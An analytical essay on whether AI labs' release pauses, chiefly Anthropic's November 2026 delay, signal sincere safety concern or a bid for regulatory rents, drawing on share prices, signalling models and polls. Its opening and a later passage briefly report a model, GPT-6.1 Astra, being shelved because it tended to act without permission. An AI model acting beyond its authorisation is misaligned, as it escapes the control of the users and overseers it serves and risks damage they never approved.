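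When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up the revenue the model would have earned with its faults. Shelving a finished model looks more expensive than postponing one that doesn't exist, since OpenAI had already paid to develop Astra and could have started charging for it within weeks. But the company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorized behaviour. Many businesses would hesitate to buy an agent that might act without permission, and OpenAI could have faced claims for any damage it did. A sincere lab and a cynical one could therefore both have decided that the model wasn't ready to sell.

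Anthropic's hold on new releases in November is similar. According to Scripps News, Amodei wrote that such setbacks had caused "costly delays". The delays probably cost Anthropic money sooner than the postponed training run did, but they also spared it the trouble that misused models would have caused.

### How expensive a pause Anthropic could survive

Cash alone would give Anthropic a very high affordability limit, B. It had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, and its November flotation raised about $81 billion. Ignoring earnings and spending in between, the total is roughly $213 billion, nearly seven times the upper bound on revenue lost to a six-week delay.

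But Anthropic has promised much of its future income to the companies that supply its computers. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal estimate of around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, most of it under contracts that Anthropic can't cancel. Other totals reach $900 billion, depending on which contracts they include. The $450 billion estimate averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, while third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. If growth stopped for long, little would remain for salaries and everything else.

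NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that slower growth than expected could strain Anthropic's finances and even lead it to default on its debts, because most of its computing costs are fixed while its customers pay according to how much they use its models. Google and Meta could fall back on advertising, but Anthropic earns nearly all its money from AI.

Anthropic's shareholders could make a long pause harder, but they couldn't easily forbid one. The founders jointly control a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, according to Mowshowitz. The directors must also weigh the company's public-benefit purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Unhappy investors can still sell. At the end of November, investors valued the company at about 40 times its revenue over the past year, which makes sense only if it keeps growing rapidly. A collapse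 in the share price would make it harder to raise money for computers, and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more of them than it has ordered.

Competition probably limits how long Anthropic could pause more tightly than money does. The leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The research institute Epoch AI, cited in Yeni Şafak, estimates that the best freely downloadable models trail the leading commercial ones by only about four months. If a lab stopped improving its products for that long, its customers could get something comparable elsewhere almost for free.

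Suppose Anthropic could stop all growth for three months before it lost its place at the frontier. By the same method, a pause that long would reduce its revenue over a year by about $18 billion if it would otherwise have grown by 20 percent a quarter, or $62 billion at 47 percent. Its profit would fall by less than its revenue, but lost customers would add to the damage. A reasonable guess for B is therefore tens of billions of dollars, well below the $213 billion in cash.

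Anthropic's behaviour in September suggests that its leaders saw little room to fall behind. A week after Amodei called for a slower industry, the company was considering a new release to counter the momentum of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to three people quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). It released Claude Opus 5.5 three days after that report. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not pace the frontier alone, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up its own research. Companies write prospectuses to attract investors, so this one may understate how much Anthropic would sacrifice.

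### The day the shares rose

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45 on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, according to an Associated Press report on WPXI's website. The company's market value increased by about $190 billion to $1.42 trillion, so investors appeared to have rewarded the pause.

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn from everything it does. The rise could include a regulatory rent, or greater trust from customers, reduced by the cost of the delay. It could also have little to do with the announcement. At least five other things were affecting the price that day:

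- MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close of trading, which obliged funds that track those indexes to buy them.
- Reuters reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Shares in four large internet-security companies rose between 8 and 12 percent.
- Investors were speculating that Anthropic's November revenue had beaten expectations.
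- The shares were recovering from a low of $73.85 on 25 November. They had already climbed 24 percent by the Friday before the essay.
- Other technology shares were rising too. The Nasdaq index gained 1.45 percent, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, gained 7.4 percent, according to 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*.

OpenAI added a sixth on the same day by publishing its own call for limits on superintelligence and asking every frontier lab to make the same commitment. An investor who hoped the leading labs would stop racing one another could have welcomed both announcements.

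The size of the rise makes the rent an unlikely explanation for all of it. Even the high estimate of the expected rent, with its implausibly generous assumptions, came to only $160 billion. To explain a $190 billion gain by rents alone, investors would have had to be more optimistic still. They would also have had to overlook a warning in the prospectus, described in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, that a serious accident could bring sweeping regulation that hurt the business. (Prospectuses list almost anything that could go wrong, so the warning doesn't prove that Anthropic expected no rents.)

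The rise doesn't show that the delay was free, either. A loss of $2 billion would have reduced the company's value by less than 0.2 percent, which nobody could detect in a share price that had moved by 24 percent the week before. Even a loss of $32 billion would have reduced it by only 2.6 percent. Investors who had read the prospectus also already knew that Anthropic had delayed a training run by more than a month, so they had probably allowed for much of the cost before trading began.

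### How to look for rents in share prices

Economists try to separate such causes with an event study, the method they used on the cigarette advertising ban. They usually need months of earlier prices to estimate how a share normally moves with the market, but Anthropic's shares had traded for less than two weeks. The market's movement leaves 14.4 percentage points of the rise unexplained if the shares normally moved in step with the Nasdaq, or 11.5 points if they normally moved three times as much. In both cases, the unexplained part combines any effect of the essay with those of the index purchases, the encryption report and the revenue rumours.

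Prices during the day could narrow this down a little. The shares opened at $96.71, 5.3 percent above Friday's close, and Nolan put the early rise at about 7 percent. If investors had absorbed the essay by then, more than half of the day's gain came from something else. But they may have needed more time to absorb a 4,000-word essay on AI regulation, and the encryption report could also have moved the opening price.

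Other companies' shares offer a better test, because each explanation predicts a different pattern. If investors expected a licensing regime that protected the leaders, all the leaders' shares should rise, and shares in companies hoping to join them should fall. If investors thought the delay would send customers elsewhere, Anthropic's shares should fall and its rivals' should rise.

| What investors came to expect | Anthropic | Other leading labs | Would-be entrants | Chipmakers |
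|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing that protects the leaders | Up | Up | Down | Unclear |
| Customers leaving because of the delay | Down | Up | Up | Little change |
| Customers trusting Anthropic more | Up | Down or no change | Down or no change | Little change |
| All labs spending less on the race | Up | Up | Unclear | Down |
| A general recovery in AI shares | Up | Up | Up | Up |
| What happened on 30 November | Up 15.9% | Alphabet up 7.4% | No good measure | Nvidia up 1.4%, Broadcom up 3.8% |

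Alphabet's rise fits a general recovery as well as it fits the licensing explanation. Google also owns part of Anthropic, so Alphabet's shares should rise when Anthropic's do, even if investors expect nothing from regulation. The chipmakers' gains are slight evidence that investors did not expect labs to cut spending, since a cut would have hurt Nvidia and Broadcom first.

The most useful evidence would come from the share prices of would-be entrants. A market recovery raises them along with everyone else's, whereas protective licensing should lower them. But many AI start-ups are private and have no daily share price. OpenAI had no public shares either, so the comparison among leading labs is also incomplete.

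A study would also have to separate the effect of the pause from the effect of the proposals Amodei published alongside it. He could have published the proposals without delaying anything, so if investors bought Anthropic's shares because they liked them, R shouldn't include that gain.

Researchers could begin to separate investors' views of licensing from their views of a pause by comparing market reactions on several days. A committee vote or a veto threat changes the chance of licensing without any lab pausing. If Anthropic and other established labs repeatedly gained value on good news for licensing and lost value on bad news, investors probably expected those labs to earn rents from it. A later delay announced without a legislative request would then help show what investors thought of the pause alone. This evidence would still show only investors' beliefs, which may differ from those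 of the executives who made the decision.

For now, the price on 30 November rules out only the highest estimates of C. If investors had thought the six-week delay would cost Anthropic $300 billion, the day's other news would have had to add nearly $500 billion, or 40 percent of the company's value, for the price to rise as much as it did.

Executives at other labs may go further and conclude from the same headlines that shareholders reward a company for announcing a delay. They would then expect their own next pause to cost less, and a cynical lab would need a smaller regulatory rent to make pausing worthwhile, even if index funds did most of the buying.

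## What observers can learn when some cynical labs would also pause

If cynical labs came to expect a profit from pausing, more of them would pause, and outsiders would have less reason to believe that the next pause was sincere. The calculations so far assumed that a lab could collect the same rent whatever people thought of its motives. But a legislator who suspects a ploy may refuse to vote for the rules the lab wants. In that case, each cynical lab that pauses reduces what the others could gain by copying it, and some of them will choose not to pause.

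### A reward that depends on being believed

A simple model can only illustrate how this ends, because nobody knows how closely legislators' votes follow their trust in a lab.

Let q be the chance, before any pause, that a lab is sincere. Sincere labs always pause. R now stands for the rent a lab could expect if legislators were certain it was sincere. A lab that pauses can expect R multiplied by the probability legislators assign to its being sincere, so it can expect half of R if they put that probability at 50 percent. A lab that doesn't pause gets nothing.

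In an example with 100 labs, 30 are sincere, 70 are strategic, and a pause costs each lab 0.5R. If all 70 strategic labs paused, only 30 percent of the pausing labs would be sincere, so each would spend 0.5R to gain 0.3R, and some strategic labs would do better not to pause. If no strategic labs paused, legislators would trust every pause completely, and a strategic lab could gain R by spending 0.5R. In equilibrium, 30 of the 70 strategic labs pause. Half of the 60 pausing labs are then sincere, so the reward is 0.5R and a strategic lab does equally well whether or not it pauses.

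In this partly separating outcome, strategic labs pause about 43 percent of the time. Observers who see a lab pause raise their estimate of the probability that it is sincere from 30 to 50 percent.

The general result follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If strategic labs pause with probability m, the belief after a pause is

q / (q + (1 − q)m).

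A strategic lab breaks even when R times this belief equals C, so more of them pause until the belief falls to C / R. This happens when C / R is between q and 1. If C / R is at most q, every strategic lab pauses and the belief stays at q. If C exceeds R, no strategic lab pauses, so a pause still proves sincerity.

With a fixed rent of $50 billion and an affordability limit of $40 billion, no pause could set a sincere lab apart. The model gives a less bleak answer, again with q at 30 percent:

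| Cost of the pause, C | Strategic labs that pause | Belief that a pausing lab is sincere |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | All | 30% |
| $20 billion | 64% | 40% |
| $25 billion | 43% | 50% |
| $40 billion (the most a lab can afford) | 11% | 80% |
| More than $50 billion | None | 100% |

When the limit B is below R, the strongest belief a lab can create is therefore the larger of q and B / R. If that belief is 80 percent, one pausing lab in five would still be cynical. Outsiders would not have proof that a pausing lab is sincere, but they would know much more than before.

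Sincere labs would prefer to pause under these conditions. When strategic labs break even, the reward exactly covers the cost of the pause, so a sincere lab gains the extra safety at no net cost.

### Suspicious audiences

Legislators' belief after a pause depends on C / R and not on q. Suppose they start out thinking that only 10 labs in 100 are sincere. A pause that costs half of R still raises their belief to 50 percent, because only 10 of the 90 strategic labs find it worthwhile to join in. More suspicious legislators deter more imitators, so seeing a pause changes their belief by more.

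This applies only to the people whose trust determines the reward. Others can watch the same pause and still disagree about whether the lab is sincere. In the first example, a sincere lab was certain to pause and a strategic one had a 43 percent chance of doing so, so a pause multiplies the odds of sincerity by about 2.3. A journalist who thought the chance of sincerity was 10 percent should raise it to 21 percent, and one who thought it was 60 percent should raise it to 78 percent.

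If legislators ignored every pause, a cynical lab would have no reason to pause. The only labs still pausing would be sincere ones that valued the added safety at more than the full cost, so legislators would be wrong to ignore them.

A more serious doubt is about the assumption that a pause earns nothing unless people believe it is sincere. A pause by a widely distrusted lab might still frighten voters into demanding licensing. Suppose the lab can count on a fifth of R however cynical it looks, and the rest depends on belief. If the pause costs half of R, belief that the lab is sincere rises from 30 to 37.5 percent instead of 50. If the lab can count on 30 percent of R, every strategic lab pauses and outsiders learn nothing from the pause.

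The model also assumes that a lab which doesn't pause is cynical. That seems too harsh, because a sincere lab might keep going if it believed that stopping alone would only let a more careless rival take the lead.

### Why larger rewards can make motives harder to read

So far, we have assumed that all labs face the same cost and reward. But real labs differ in how much they want money and how good they are at getting it. Economists have found that such differences make a good deed harder to interpret as the reward for it grows.

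*Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) considers people who give blood, volunteer or otherwise help others. Each acts from some mixture of concern for the cause, desire for payment and desire for a good reputation. Observers see only how much the person does, which reflects the sum of these motives.

Without payment, and if everyone cares equally about reputation, a large contribution can come only from concern for the cause. With payment, it may also come from someone who is unusually keen on money. Bénabou and Tirole work out how much of an unexpectedly large contribution observers should credit to concern. If the two motives are unrelated, the share is

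1 / (1 + y²s²),

where y is the rate of payment and s is how widely people vary in their desire for money, relative to how widely they vary in their concern. If they vary equally, s is 1. Observers should then credit concern with the whole of the surprise when there is no payment, half of it when y is 1, and a fifth when y is 2.

People who care about their reputation may do less when offered payment. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment in which Mellström and Johannesson invited 238 people to join a blood-donor program. Without payment, 52 percent of the women and 28 percent of the men agreed. When the researchers offered about $7, the women's rate fell to 30 percent, while the men's rose to 37 percent, a change that could be due to chance. When participants could give the money to a cancer charity, the women's rate returned to 53 percent. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that the women may have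 cared more than the men did about being seen, or seeing themselves, as compassionate.

When a lab pauses, as when someone is paid to donate, outsiders see one act and have to judge how much each possible motive contributed to it. Publicity makes this harder. Bénabou and Tirole show that when people differ in how much they care about appearances, a more visible good deed arouses more suspicion that it was done for show. Anthropic announced its November delay in a public essay soon after its flotation, so outsiders have to consider recruitment and the share price, as well as regulation, as possible motives.

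The comparison fails on the size of the payment, because everyone in the experiment knew the fee was about $7, whereas reasonable guesses about a lab's expected rent differ by a factor of dozens. A blood donor also gets the fee whatever anyone thinks of her, but a lab may lose its rent if nobody believes it, which discourages cynics. A large rent seems less likely to put off a sincere lab than a fee is to put off a donor, because a lab that fears a catastrophe has a reason to pause even if people call it greedy.

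### What a lab would do if nobody were watching

In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) model people as differing in two ways. A person's "natural action" is what she would do if nobody were drawing conclusions from it, and her "gaming ability" is how easily she can do more than that to impress observers. As the stakes rise, observers learn more about gaming ability and less about natural actions.

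*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2020) uses for further analysis a simple version of its model, in which people add to their natural action in proportion to the stakes and to their gaming ability. In an invented example, a careful lab would pause for six weeks with nobody watching and has a gaming ability of 1. A slick lab would pause for two weeks with nobody watching and has a gaming ability of 3, perhaps because it can continue most of its research during a pause.

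| Stakes | Careful lab's pause | Slick lab's pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 1 | 7 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 2 | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 3 | 9 weeks | 11 weeks |

When nothing is at stake, outsiders can identify the more careful lab by its longer pause. At stakes of 2, they can't tell the labs apart, and at stakes of 3, they would pick the wrong one if they judged by the length of the pause alone.

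This is a real difficulty with judging labs by the length of their pauses. Much of what a lab does happens out of sight, so its natural action is close to what outsiders want to know. But Frankel and Kartik treat the extra effort as gaming that benefits no one else. If the slick lab really stops dangerous work for eleven weeks, the public gets eleven weeks of added safety, whatever the lab's reason. Their argument also depends on labs differing in gaming ability. If all labs had the same ability, outsiders could subtract the same number of weeks from each pause to find each lab's natural action.

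Frankel and Kartik find that letting more people observe an action can leave the original observers less informed. When Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022, it was a small company and no licensing law was expected. By November 2026, shareholders, customers and Congress were watching, and each gave the company another reason to look careful. AI safety researchers who had watched Anthropic since its early days could therefore conclude less from a delay in 2026 than from a similar one in 2022.

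An observer can recover some of this information by committing in advance to react less strongly than the evidence will seem to justify, as Frankel and Kartik show in their later work. The weaker reaction makes gaming less attractive, so the evidence becomes more reliable. In their main example, when natural action and gaming ability are unrelated, the best reaction is at least about 79 percent as strong as the one observers would settle into without a commitment. A school or a lender could write such a rule down. Congress would find it harder, because its members can't bind themselves or their successors to react less strongly to a dramatic pause.

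Higher stakes don't always make a signal less informative. *Stakes and Signals*, a working paper on Brazilian exams, compares similar students who took the same test either as a school accountability exercise or for admission to leading universities. The gap between richer and poorer students widened when admission was at stake, perhaps because richer families paid for test preparation. But the scores also predicted college performance better. Whatever helped students prepare for the test seems to have helped them in college too.

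A long pause might be a good sign about a lab even if the lab paused for show, because labs with large security teams can make better use of three idle months and may well be safer. But labs with large lobbying teams can also gain more from a pause, and a large lobbying team gives the public no reason to think a lab is safer.

### Whether the danger is real

A government deciding whether to regulate is more directly concerned with how serious the danger is and what it would cost to reduce it than with a lab's motive, which the discussion so far has assumed outsiders need to know. A lab can be right or wrong about the danger and the cost whether it is sincere or cynical.

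*A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò 2008) shows how a government can learn something true from a firm that cares only about profit. Two firms make the same product with a dirty technology. A clean technology would cost more, but the government doesn't know how much more. It would require the clean technology if it knew the extra cost was low, but given what it knows now, it prefers not to. One firm is better than the other at using the clean technology, so requiring it would hurt the rival more and increase the better firm's profit, even if the extra cost were high. The better firm would therefore claim that the cost was low in either case, so the government rightly ignores the claim. But the firm can also adopt the clean technology before anyone requires it.

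In one of Denicolò's numerical examples, a firm earns a profit of 100 in the unregulated market. If the clean technology is cheap, adopting it early costs the firm nothing, and regulation would raise its profit to 156. If the technology is expensive, early adoption cuts its profit to 56, and regulation would later raise it to only 127. A firm that bluffs by adopting the expensive technology early therefore gives up 44 now for an extra 27 later. That pays only if the period after regulation counts for at least 1.65 times as much as the period before, perhaps because it lasts longer. Below that level, the firm adopts early only when the technology is cheap, so the government can regulate with confidence when it sees early adoption, even though the firm's only aim was to hurt its rival.

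If the future counts for more than that, the firm sometimes bluffs when the technology is expensive. Denicolò's government has to choose between regulating and not regulating, so the bluffing continues until the government is exactly undecided, and it then regulates only some of the time. Sometimes it regulates when it shouldn't. (In another possible outcome, the government takes any early move as a sign of high costs and nobody makes one. Denicolò considers this less reasonable.)

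Suppose legislators faced an all-or-nothing choice and would pass licensing only if they were at least 60 percent sure that a lab was sincere. If a pause cost less than the rent, enough cynical labs would imitate it to bring legislators' confidence in a pausing lab down to 60 percent. A more expensive pause, still below the rent, would make licensing more likely to follow, but it wouldn't make legislators any surer of the lab. The B / R limit on belief therefore holds only if the reward rises smoothly with trust.

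Denicolò's real example is Arco, an oil company that had developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s. In 1992 California adopted strict petrol standards over the objections of the industry's association. Arco, the largest firm, supported the standards and had asked the regulators to base them on its own product. The industry became more concentrated afterwards, so Arco may well have gained at its rivals' expense. But its petrol also showed the regulators that a company could meet a stricter standard. (Denicolò cites DuPont too, though he relies on the contested account in which it already held the key patents.)

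A pause by a cynical lab could be informative in the same way. When Anthropic keeps to its 14-day wait and stays at the frontier, regulators learn that a lab can tolerate such a delay. They learn much less about the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Like the government in Denicolò's model, they learn about the cost of precaution. But that government already knows how much harm the dirty technology does, while in AI the harm is the main thing people disagree about.

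Even a cynical lab's pause can sometimes reveal a danger. Suppose a lab would earn $10 billion by releasing a reliable model, but lost customers and lawsuits would reduce that to $2 billion if the model tended to act without permission. If withholding either model would bring in $5 billion in regulatory rents, a purely commercial lab would release the reliable model and withhold the unreliable one. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders could therefore infer that something was wrong with the model without deciding whether OpenAI's leaders were good people. The inference is weaker for a catastrophe that would harm everyone, because the lab's earnings reflect only a small part of that harm.

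Even a sincere lab can pause by mistake. Suppose the government puts the chance of a serious danger at 20 percent, and a sincere lab would pause 80 percent of the time if the danger were real and 30 percent of the time if it weren't. If everyone knows the lab is sincere, its pause should raise the government's estimate to 40 percent. If the lab is equally likely to be sincere or cynical, and a cynical lab would pause in any case, the estimate should rise only to about 26 percent. Doubts about motive weaken the warning, but most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the chance that honest people are mistaken, which a longer pause can't remove.

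A lab's motive matters more after the government has heard the warning. If the government lets the lab decide which work is exempt from a pause, or when safeguards are good enough to resume, it is relying on the lab's good faith as well as its information.

### How far people trusted AI companies in 2026

Polls suggest that most Americans would start with a low estimate of q, though no pollster seems to have asked whether a lab would give up profit for safety. In a Quinnipiac University poll covered in The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, only 5 percent of respondents thought that organisations representing their interests were driving AI development, and 47 percent thought they weren't. CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults in May why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities picked gaining power and replacing workers, but smaller majorities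 also picked scientific and medical progress, so many people evidently think the companies have mixed motives. In October, Johnson (2026) wrote in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters did not trust the industry's leaders to act in society's best interests.

Voters distrust the companies that talk most about safety as well as the others. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a consultancy's press release, describes a May survey of 1,566 registered voters. When asked which of eight technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59 percent chose none or were unsure. Google came first with 10 percent. Voters who viewed Amodei negatively outnumbered those who viewed him positively by 33 percentage points, and the gap for Altman was 51 points. The survey took place before any of the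 pauses announced that autumn, so we can't tell from it whether they changed anyone's mind.

The size of the rent depends more on the officials who would write or veto a licensing law than on the public. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* quotes the vice president as saying that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them". Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have repeatedly warned that a slowdown brokered by the leading labs could lock in their lead. The TechRadar article, from September, also criticized the labs for not saying which future model would arrive later, but Anthropic has since announced such a delay.

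The investor Gavin Baker, quoted by Olson, said that Amodei was surely sincere but that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". Baker did not want "a few humans in control of intelligence". No pause, however expensive, could answer Baker's objections, because it would prove Amodei's sincerity, which Baker already accepts.

Independent inspectors could make the lab's motive less important, but sceptics also distrust the inspectors. Olson notes that Anthropic has suggested METR as an outside evaluator and that sceptics object to the financial and personal ties between the two organisations.

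Many people who distrust the labs still believe their warnings. In an AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

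These answers cast doubt on the assumption that a pause brings rules only if people trust the lab. Voters who already fear AI might see a pause as confirming their fears and demand licensing, even if they still think the lab is cynical. A cynical lab could then collect part of the rent without fooling anyone. But 58 percent of the voters in the Veleonis survey already favoured more federal regulation in May, so a lab can't expect to gain much by persuading them.

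## Reducing the reward instead of lengthening the pause

A lab that can't afford a pause long enough to deter imitators can try to make imitation less rewarding. If it irreversibly gives up most of the expected rent, R, a shorter pause may cost an imitator more than the remaining rent.

The lab can argue for a law that adds less to the leaders' profits, or promise away its own share of the gain.

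### Sinking costs and tying hands

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon describes two ways a government can convince others that it would fight over something. It can sink costs, for example by spending money to mobilize troops, or it can tie its hands, for example by making a public threat that voters would punish it for abandoning. It bears sunk costs whatever happens next, but tying its hands does it little harm if nobody challenges the threat. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands.

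The cost of a pause is mostly sunk, because the lab loses revenue whether or not a law follows. A binding promise to give up the rent instead ties the lab's hands, because the lab pays only if licensing comes, and it can then pay out of the profits the law brings. The lab therefore doesn't have to find the money while its rivals are catching up, which is when the affordability limit matters.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two types of cost. Instalment costs come due later whatever happens, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. Reducible costs come at the start, but the signaller can offset them by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, sunk costs, tied hands and instalments made a signal more credible only when the costs were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. Quek studied signals between states, but a lab could try something similar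 by handing over a large deposit that it would get back only if it kept its promise.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). Its examples of tying hands include public commitments to test AI models, and it treats Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 as an instalment cost. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about these costs differently from governments. A president who backs down may lose an election, but a lab that drops a public commitment may get only a week of bad press. A lab therefore probably needs a contract or a law to tie its hands firmly.

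### Exempting smaller companies

A lab can back rules that bind only the largest developers. Such rules keep out fewer competitors, so they add less to the leaders' profits, and exempt companies can grow and compete away the leaders' advantage sooner. The FRONTIER Act, for example, covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

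The lab can't guarantee an exemption, because Congress sets the threshold. The lab might also regain its protection without doing anything, because more companies will be able to afford 10^26 operations as computing becomes cheaper. A rule that exempts nearly every start-up today could cover many of them in five years. A threshold set as a fraction of the largest training run would avoid this.

Small-company exemptions do little for a large challenger. In his Townhall column, Erickson names Meta as the competitor most exposed to a federal approval process. But he also says Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year, so no such exemption would cover it.

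A sincere lab may have its own doubts about exemptions, since a small company could also build a dangerous model.

### Keeping full liability for harm

Erickson objected in September that Amodei had asked for transparency and outside audits in his essay but had not mentioned product liability, which "would cost Anthropic". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying in November that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect them from liability. Amodei also said that liability is not enough by itself, and Mowshowitz agreed.

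Keeping existing liability reduces R less than it might seem to, because R counts only profit that the new law would add, and people can already sue Anthropic. It rules out a new shield against lawsuits but leaves the gain from weaker competition. If licensing would add $10 billion a year to a lab's profits by keeping out competitors, and a shield would add another $3 billion, a lab that refused the shield would still gain the $10 billion. To reduce that gain, it would have to accept more liability than it has now, perhaps for harm it caused despite taking reasonable care. Amodei instead asked for responsibility based on fault, in line with existing law.

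A lab could partly bind itself by contract, promising business customers that it would pay for damage its models caused and never cite its licence as a defence. Other people harmed by a model would gain nothing unless the promise covered them too. The lab could later escape this promise by lobbying for a law that shields it from liability, and a catastrophe could bankrupt it before it had paid for all the damage.

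### Accepting stricter state law

Amodei also wrote that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. The alternative is preemption, in which federal law overrides state rules. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to CCIA, a technology trade group. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a patchwork of state rules is costly and self-defeating, and that a federal law should replace it. A lab that accepts stricter state rules gives up some of the savings from a single national standard.

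But those rules could also increase the rent. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, told a panel in December that inconsistent requirements could be especially expensive for smaller businesses. Schruers speaks for companies that want a national standard, but his point resembles Erickson's about audits. Unlike a start-up, a leading lab can hire lawyers for fifty states. State law reduces the leaders' rent only if it falls mainly on them, as the transparency laws in California and New York do.

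A lab could promise to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, though it couldn't stop Congress from overriding them for everyone else. The words "primarily" and "most areas" also allow Amodei to support preemption where it would help Anthropic most. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)). Even temporary preemption could be valuable. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" when he complained about a proposal to override state rules for that long.

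### What the November concessions prove

Supporting a term in an essay costs a lab little, because Congress writes the law. Suppose a liability shield would be worth $5 billion to Anthropic, and Amodei's essay reduced the chance of getting one by one percentage point. The essay's expected cost to the company would then be $50 million, compared with $2.4 billion for the low estimate of the expected rent. The essay would have cost nothing if Congress was never going to grant a shield.

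Amodei seems to have given up even less by conceding on state law, because one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors already wanted stricter state laws to survive. Rep. Lori Trahan, whose party was about to take control of the House, had released an outline of a revised bill with that provision on 19 November, eleven days before the essay.

His record counts for more, because he publicly fought a 2025 attempt to block state AI laws. That was long before Erickson's column, so he didn't invent the position to answer this year's critics. Opposing the attempt also put him at odds with an administration that had the power to hurt Anthropic and did so.

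However, the same essay also proposed stronger licensing powers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reads two of its principles together as close to "a license to train", because they would let an agency stop a company from training a model at all. That power might add more to the leaders' profits than liability and state law would take away, so we can't conclude that R fell. The essay is still evidence against the narrower charge that Amodei wanted regulation in place of liability.

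Amodei has weakly committed Anthropic to not backing a shield, because doing so now would embarrass the company. Anthropic would commit itself more strongly by helping to defeat a bill that offered the labs both licences and a shield, which would mean giving up rent it could otherwise have collected.

### Taxing or auctioning licences

A government could also let the rent arise and then collect it. If a licence adds $10 billion a year to a lab's profits but costs $8 billion a year, the lab gains only $2 billion a year.

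If officials auctioned licences, they wouldn't need to work out what one was worth, because the labs' bids would show it. But an auction requires more serious bidders than licences. If four frontier labs were bidding for five licences, each could bid almost nothing. With three licences, the government would raise plenty of money but shut one lab out, leaving the market less competitive. A flat annual fee would add to the fixed costs that deter start-ups, while a fee that rises with revenue would be easier on them.

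A tax on all of a lab's profits wouldn't make a cynical lab less willing to pause. Amodei suggested in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that taxes on "relevant companies" could help pay for income support if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers. But a 40 percent profits tax takes the same share of the rent from pausing as it does of the profit from not pausing. If a pause brings in $50 billion of rent and costs $40 billion in lost profit, the after-tax figures are $30 billion and $24 billion, so the lab still gains by pausing. To reduce that incentive, the tax has to fall on the licence itself.

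A lab can't impose such a tax on itself, and supporting one would require as little sacrifice as supporting liability. If Congress passed the tax, the lab could lobby for a lower rate or shift some of a revenue-based fee to customers.

### Pledging profits in advance

A lab can give money away without an act of Congress. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a binding contract to donate part of any extraordinary profits. In its illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on annual profits up to 0.1 percent of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. It owes 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world product, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above 10 percent. A company that earned $5 trillion in 2060, in a world economy of $268 trillion, would owe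 about $488 billion.

O'Keefe and colleagues call signing the clause a "convincing, costly signal" of a company's intention to develop AI ethically, but they also argue that it would cost little. They put the expected cost at about $649 million in today's terms, assuming a 10 percent discount rate, a 1 percent chance that the company earns such profits by 2060 and, if it does, the same payment every year forever. They add that signing could help a company recruit staff and avoid hostile taxes, and might benefit it overall. If so, a cynical company would sign too, and we could not infer its motives from its signature.

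The original clause would also capture little of these rents. Its threshold, 0.1 percent of gross world product, is currently more than $100 billion a year. Even in the high estimate of R, licensing adds only $80 billion a year to one lab's profits. If that pushed the lab's total profits past the threshold, the lab would owe 1 percent of the excess.

A lab that wanted to give up its regulatory rent could write a different contract that took effect only if Congress passed a licensing law. The lab could promise to give away 80 percent of its gains from the law. Nobody could observe what it would have earned without the law, so the contract would need a proxy for those gains, such as an independent estimate or a fixed percentage of revenue.

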